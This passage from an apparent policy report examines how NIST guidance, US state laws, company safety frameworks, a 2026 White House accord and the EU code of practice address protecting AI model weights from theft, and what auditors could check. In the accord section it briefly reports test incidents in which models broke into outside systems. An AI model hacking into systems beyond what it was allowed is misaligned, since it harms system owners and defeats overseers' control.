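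The furniture firm might rate the impact of its image generator being stolen as moderate, because a competitor could take much of its business, and rate the other two impacts as low. Its repository would then get the moderate baseline. The table lists some of the controls most relevant to weights and shows which of the three baselines include each one.

| Control in SP 800-53 | Low | Moderate | High |
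|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of physical access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Least privilege | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption of stored data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for tampering | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penetration testing | No | No | Yes |
| Two-person approval | No | No | No |
| Prevention of data exfiltration | No | No | No |

Even the low baseline includes staff screening, which the AI guidance omits, and the moderate baseline makes encryption standard instead of optional. A developer who applied a baseline would find it harder to justify skipping these basic protections than one who relied on the AI guidance alone.

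The last two rows show a serious gap. Two-person approval and measures against exfiltration (moving data out of a network without permission) are in the catalog but not in any of the baselines, so a developer could apply the entire high baseline and still let one administrator copy the weights. NIST designed the baselines as starting points, and its stated assumptions exclude organizations that face insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time). Organizations that face either threat are supposed to add controls, and a leading AI company faces both.

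An impact grade is harder to argue down than a risk estimate. A developer can lower its risk estimate by deciding that a state is unlikely to attempt a theft, but that would not lower the repository's impact grade, which is based on the assumption that the breach has happened. The developer could still understate the harm, but it would have to make claims about what the model can do, which outsiders can test more easily than claims about a foreign government's intentions.

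The grades are coarse, however, so a model that could help kill a few people and one that could help kill a million would both be graded high. FIPS 199 also counts an organization's own losses, so the furniture firm's harmless model could be graded high if its theft would ruin the firm.

Taking the highest of the three grades can also produce odd results. An open model's weights don't need to be secret, but a high integrity grade alone could put the developer's repository under the high baseline, including controls that only protect secrecy. NIST lets organizations tailor a baseline by dropping controls that serve no purpose and adding others. The developer could also store open and closed models separately, so that one dangerous model doesn't determine the grade for the rest.

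### Overlays for AI developers

A control overlay is a baseline that someone has tailored for a particular kind of system and published for others to use. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST lists model weights and configuration settings among the components the overlays will address.

The developer overlay matters most for weights. NIST has described it as a mapping of the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and the draft of AI 800-1. With it, every developer would start from the same selection of SP 800-53 controls instead of searching the full catalog alone. Because the overlay would draw on the AI 800-1 draft, that draft would have some practical effect even if NIST never finishes it.

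NIST marked this mapping "resources pending", which suggests that it depends on money and staff. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) put the developer overlay fourth in its planned order of release, as Interagency Report 8605C, after an overview and the overlays for predictive and generative AI. The outline was for predictive AI, which is used for tasks such as screening job applicants. In May 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* listed no overlay among the project's publications. The October update still described the overlays as work the project "will develop".

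Besides selecting controls, an overlay can fill in the blanks that many SP 800-53 controls leave to the organization. The control on two-person approval doesn't specify which actions require it, so a developer overlay could list copying model weights. The control on exfiltration doesn't specify how often to test the defenses, and the overlay could set a monthly test. A company that wanted weaker settings would then have to choose them deliberately.

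NIST would also have to decide how strict the overlay should be for different models. If the overlay built on the moderate baseline, the developer of a very dangerous model might wrongly assume that it was enough. If it built on the high baseline, a small firm with a harmless model could face hundreds of controls it did not need. NIST could avoid both problems by writing different versions for different impact levels, or by adding controls when a model reaches a given capability. The second option would resemble the plans in AI 800-1 that match mitigations to capabilities, except that NIST, rather than each developer, would decide which mitigations go with which capabilities.

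A developer can start without waiting for any of this, using documents that are already final. It could grade its weights repository under FIPS 199, take the matching baseline, and add two-person approval and exfiltration controls from the catalog. It could then use PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 of SP 800-218A to decide how to apply those controls to the weights, for example by allowing access only through an intermediary service.

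## What makes a developer follow guidance that is voluntary?

No US law requires a private company to follow SP 800-218A or AI 800-1. NIST's advice can still become binding if a customer puts it in a contract, a legislature writes it into a statute, or a company makes a public promise that a regulator will enforce. None of these has yet made NIST's advice on model weights compulsory. California's law comes closest, because it requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but it lets them choose the level of protection.

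### Federal purchasing

From 2022 to January 2026, the US government used its buying power to enforce part of the SSDF. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, told agencies to have each software vendor attest that it had followed NIST's guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the policy to an executive order of May 2021 and two later OMB memos. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a standard attestation form. A vendor that refused to sign could lose the sale, and lying on the form could be a crime.

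SP 800-218A does not appear to have been part of the attestation. The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*, a month before NIST published even a draft of the AI profile. The form also covered only some of the SSDF's practices, which was the main complaint of the software security group SAFECode, as its executive director wrote (Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*). PS.1.3, the task on protecting weights, is not in the SSDF. A company selling a chatbot to an agency could therefore sign truthfully without having done anything special to protect the model's weights. The weights would have gained some indirect protection, because vendors had to confirm that they kept their development environments separate and secure.

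The government then dropped the requirement in two steps. First, the Trump administration withdrew a Biden administration plan to write the attestation into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government contracts (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Then, on January 23, 2026, OMB's director rescinded both memos, calling the process "unproven and burdensome" (Vought, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026). Lipner did not find the attestation especially burdensome, since a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the SSDF's requirements anyway. If he is right, dropping the requirement matters mostly for companies with weaker programs.

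Each agency now decides what to ask of vendors. It may still use the form, and Vought's memo lists the SSDF "and associated appendices" among the optional references. SP 800-218A is a separate publication rather than an appendix, and the memo does not mention AI or model weights.

Agencies could still name PS.1.3 in contracts, but most have little reason to, because they mainly want vendors to protect agency data and keep the service running. If someone steals the weights, an agency's chatbot will work as well as before, and the theft will probably harm people outside the agency.

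Some NIST controls are mandatory for AI companies that sell to the government. Cloud services that handle federal data generally need authorization under FedRAMP, whose requirements come from SP 800-53. These controls help protect any copy of the weights on the authorized servers, but they do not apply to the computers where the company trained the model unless those are part of the same system.

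The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 may offer a better way to get developers to follow the guidance. Section 1513 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insiders and theft. The framework must draw on existing ones, including NIST's SP 800 series. The department has a stronger reason than most buyers to care about theft, because an enemy with a copy of a model the military uses could study it for weaknesses. But the framework will bind suppliers only when the department puts it into contracts.

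### State law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Mayer Brown, 2025). "Unreleased" presumably covers any weights the company has not published, including those of a closed model that customers already use.

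The framework also has to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the company must update the framework at least once a year, or whenever it makes a material change to it. A developer could meet the standards requirement by explaining how it uses SP 800-218A, but it could also choose an international or industry standard.

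SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, though it sets no minimum level of security for weights. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding through that framework. If a company publishes a rule that two people must approve every copy of its weights, then lets engineers copy them alone, it has broken the law. So would a company that published a commitment to PS.1.1 and then gave its staff direct access to the weights.

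This arrangement also encourages companies to make vague promises. A company that publicly commits to NIST's specific recommendations risks penalties if it falls short, so it is safer to promise only "appropriate safeguards", a promise it will rarely break. A careful lawyer might advise a client to follow SP 800-218A without publicly saying that it does.

Outsiders may not see much of the framework's detail, because developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act requires companies to describe and justify their redactions, as far as the reasons for them allow, and to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could read it later.

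SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model therefore has no duty under that provision to tell the state until someone gets hurt, which may be months after the theft.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. The advocacy group contrasted SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections. The version the legislature passed also called for developers to plan for "sophisticated actors". "Reasonable" is a loose legal standard, but a court can still find that a company's security fell short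 of it, whatever the company had promised.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These are disclosure duties and do not require a fixed level of security for weights.

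Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor can catch a company that does not do what it claims, which publishing a framework alone cannot do. But if the auditor measures the company against its own framework, a weak framework will be easy to satisfy.

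These laws focus on the largest companies. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may be needed. Without it, a small company with one very dangerous model could be exempt from most of the duties.

### What companies have promised

Several leading developers made public commitments on weight security before any state required them. The 2025 editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework all cover weight theft and tie security to what a model can do.

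| Company | Commitment in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | For models that need its ASL-3 standard, stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, as well as state programs that use untargeted methods |
| Google DeepMind | Match security roughly to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the dangerous capability |
| OpenAI | For models with "High" capability, apply a list of security controls, including limits on access and outside audits |
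| Meta | For models at its highest risk level, limit access to a few experts and prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor |

None of these commitments bases its security level on SP 800-218A or AI 800-1. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels, and the other companies wrote their own terms. This is understandable, because neither NIST document ranks attackers by capability.

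The promises differ a good deal. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover attacks by states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework calls for SL4 for models that could largely automate AI research, and that level is meant to stop many intelligence agencies. Meta's wording is closest to the phrase "to the extent possible" in the second draft of AI 800-1. A developer could satisfy such wording with quite weak security if stronger measures would cost too much.

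NIST's general guidance has had some influence. In a 2023 statement on frontier model security, Anthropic recommended that AI developers use the SSDF and two-party control, and suggested that the government require both in its contracts. That would have combined the two ways a voluntary standard gains force. The government did require attestation for part of the SSDF, but not two-party control over weights.

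Companies can also change their promises. In May 2025, Anthropic revised its ASL-3 standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, about a week before announcing that it had put the standard into effect. The change may have been reasonable, since a highly skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. But it shows the weakness of a standard that a company can rewrite for itself. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes, but it does not prevent them from making those changes.

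Fear of lawsuits may also influence companies. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that AI litigation is a growing business risk, citing a class action against OpenAI after one of its models was involved in a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. If people harmed by a stolen model sued its developer for negligence, a court could consider NIST's guidance when deciding what a careful company would have done. But they would first have to show that the stolen copy caused their injury, which would be difficult if the thief had hidden where the model came from.

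Some states already reward companies for following NIST's security guidance. Ohio, for example, gives a company a defense against certain lawsuits over stolen personal data if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as SP 800-53. A legislature could offer AI developers a similar defense for following SP 800-218A, but it would have to decide what counts as following a document that lets developers omit items.

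### The White House commitments of 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The government's more recent lists name SpaceX in place of xAI.) The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

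1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

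Each company is due to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, it is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before anyone had examined how it stores its weights.

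Whether the auditors will look at weights depends on how each company defines the audit. In Mascellino's account, the emphasis is on what models do, which reflects incidents earlier in 2026 when models broke into outside systems during tests. He does not list theft of weights as a risk, though a company could include it under cybersecurity. The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023 addressed weights more directly and included investing in safeguards to protect unreleased weights from insiders and cyberattacks.

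NIST documents are not the benchmark in any of these accounts. The minimum standards due in January are internal, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the government's task force on the accord, may eventually permit industry to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

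Such a body could save time by adopting NIST's text. Booth and colleagues invite standards organizations to map their guidance to SP 800-218A, so that users can see which parts correspond. For incidents caused by AI agents, the companies could start from the October 2026 practices by NIST, NSA and CISA. These practices are closer to the accord's main concern and refer to specific outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

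The accord also does not define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and could gain business from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A consultant who helped design a company's access controls should not also certify them.

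The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's independence. If an auditor publishes a favorable report on how a company tests its models for hacking ability, a reader might take it as evidence that the company is secure, even though the auditor never looked at who could copy the weights. Desai wants reports to state what the auditor left out, which would address the problem with little extra work.

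No one has announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to Duball. A company that missed the January date would face embarrassment and perhaps a displeased president. These can be strong incentives for companies that want government contracts, but they are unpredictable and work only if the failure becomes public.

### The European code's security goal

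The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act applies whether or not a developer signs, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

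Under that chapter, each company must set a security goal that names the attackers its defenses are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the goal must take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models.

The code therefore names attackers, but only in broad groups. A company cannot leave out criminals or its own employees, whereas AI 800-1 lets it do so if its threat assessment finds no serious risk from them. The company can still argue that it need not plan for states, because it decides which "other" attackers to expect. The code is also less exact than RAND's classes because it does not specify how skilled or well funded the outsiders are.

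An appendix lists measures to meet the goal, including several that NIST's AI guidance omits or makes optional. Companies should encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and run background checks on people who could get access to them. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The second draft of AI 800-1 similarly lets developers do less when a model adds little to what is already public.

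A company that sells the same model in Europe and the United States would probably not build separate defenses for each market. The European code may therefore do more to raise security at American companies than either NIST document. SP 800-218A could still help such a company meet its goal, since much of the practical work, such as limiting access and monitoring storage, is the same under both documents.

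### What an auditor could check

However an audit comes about, the auditor needs criteria that a company can fail. NIST's guidance includes some, mostly in SP 800-218A.

| NIST's advice | What an auditor could check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights separate from training data (PS.1.3) | Where the files are, and which accounts can open both | How much separation is enough |
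| Permit only indirect access to weights (PS.1.1) | Whether any employee can open or download the file | Whether the intermediary service is secure |
| Monitor weights continuously (PS.1.3, PO.5.3) | Whether an unusual copy triggers an alert | What counts as unusual, and how fast staff must react |
| Apply least privilege (PS.1.1, PS.1.3) | Whether permissions match people's current jobs | How many jobs really require access |
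| Add "risk-proportionate" controls (PS.1.3) | Whether the chosen controls exist and work | Whether the developer chose enough |
| Estimate the risk from unauthorized access (AI 800-1, Practice 3.1) | Whether an estimate exists, and what evidence supports it | Whether the estimate is right |
| Build a model that relies on secrecy only when the risk is "sufficiently mitigated" (AI 800-1, Practice 3.2) | Whether the company reached a decision before training began | What "sufficiently" means |

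The recommendation on indirect access is the easiest to test. The auditor can ask an engineer to try to download a checkpoint, then review the permissions of every other account. If the engineer gets the file, the company is not following the recommendation. To test monitoring, the auditor can have someone copy a harmless file the size of a checkpoint out of the training network and time how long the security team takes to notice.

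SP 800-218A also helps auditors because it recommends that developers keep records. Task PO.3.3 calls for tools that automatically produce evidence of security practices, and Booth and colleagues define such evidence broadly enough to include access logs. Under practice PW.1, a developer should justify any decision to relax or waive a security requirement because of its risk analysis. An auditor could therefore ask a company that does not encrypt its weights for its written reasons, and report it if the company had none.

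The auditor would have more trouble if the company did have reasons for omitting an item, because SP 800-218A lets developers omit items. The auditor might disagree with them, but could not point to a sentence the company had violated. A customer or regulator who wants a firmer result must specify in advance which items are mandatory.

AI 800-1 is harder still to audit. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) suggested that outside auditors review the records listed throughout, with particular attention to Objectives 1, 4, 5 and 6. It did not single out Objective 3, which covers unauthorized access. Perhaps AISI expected security specialists to handle that objective separately, since the draft recommends considering red teams and penetration tests for it. An auditor can still ask for the summaries of evidence and of security measures that Objective 3 lists, and check them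 against the systems themselves.

An auditor cannot tell from these records whether the security is good enough. Under the European code, the auditor could look up which attackers the company had committed to stopping and judge whether its defenses would stop them. If the only standard is that security be "commensurate with risk," the auditor has to accept the company's estimate of the risk or replace it with another guess.
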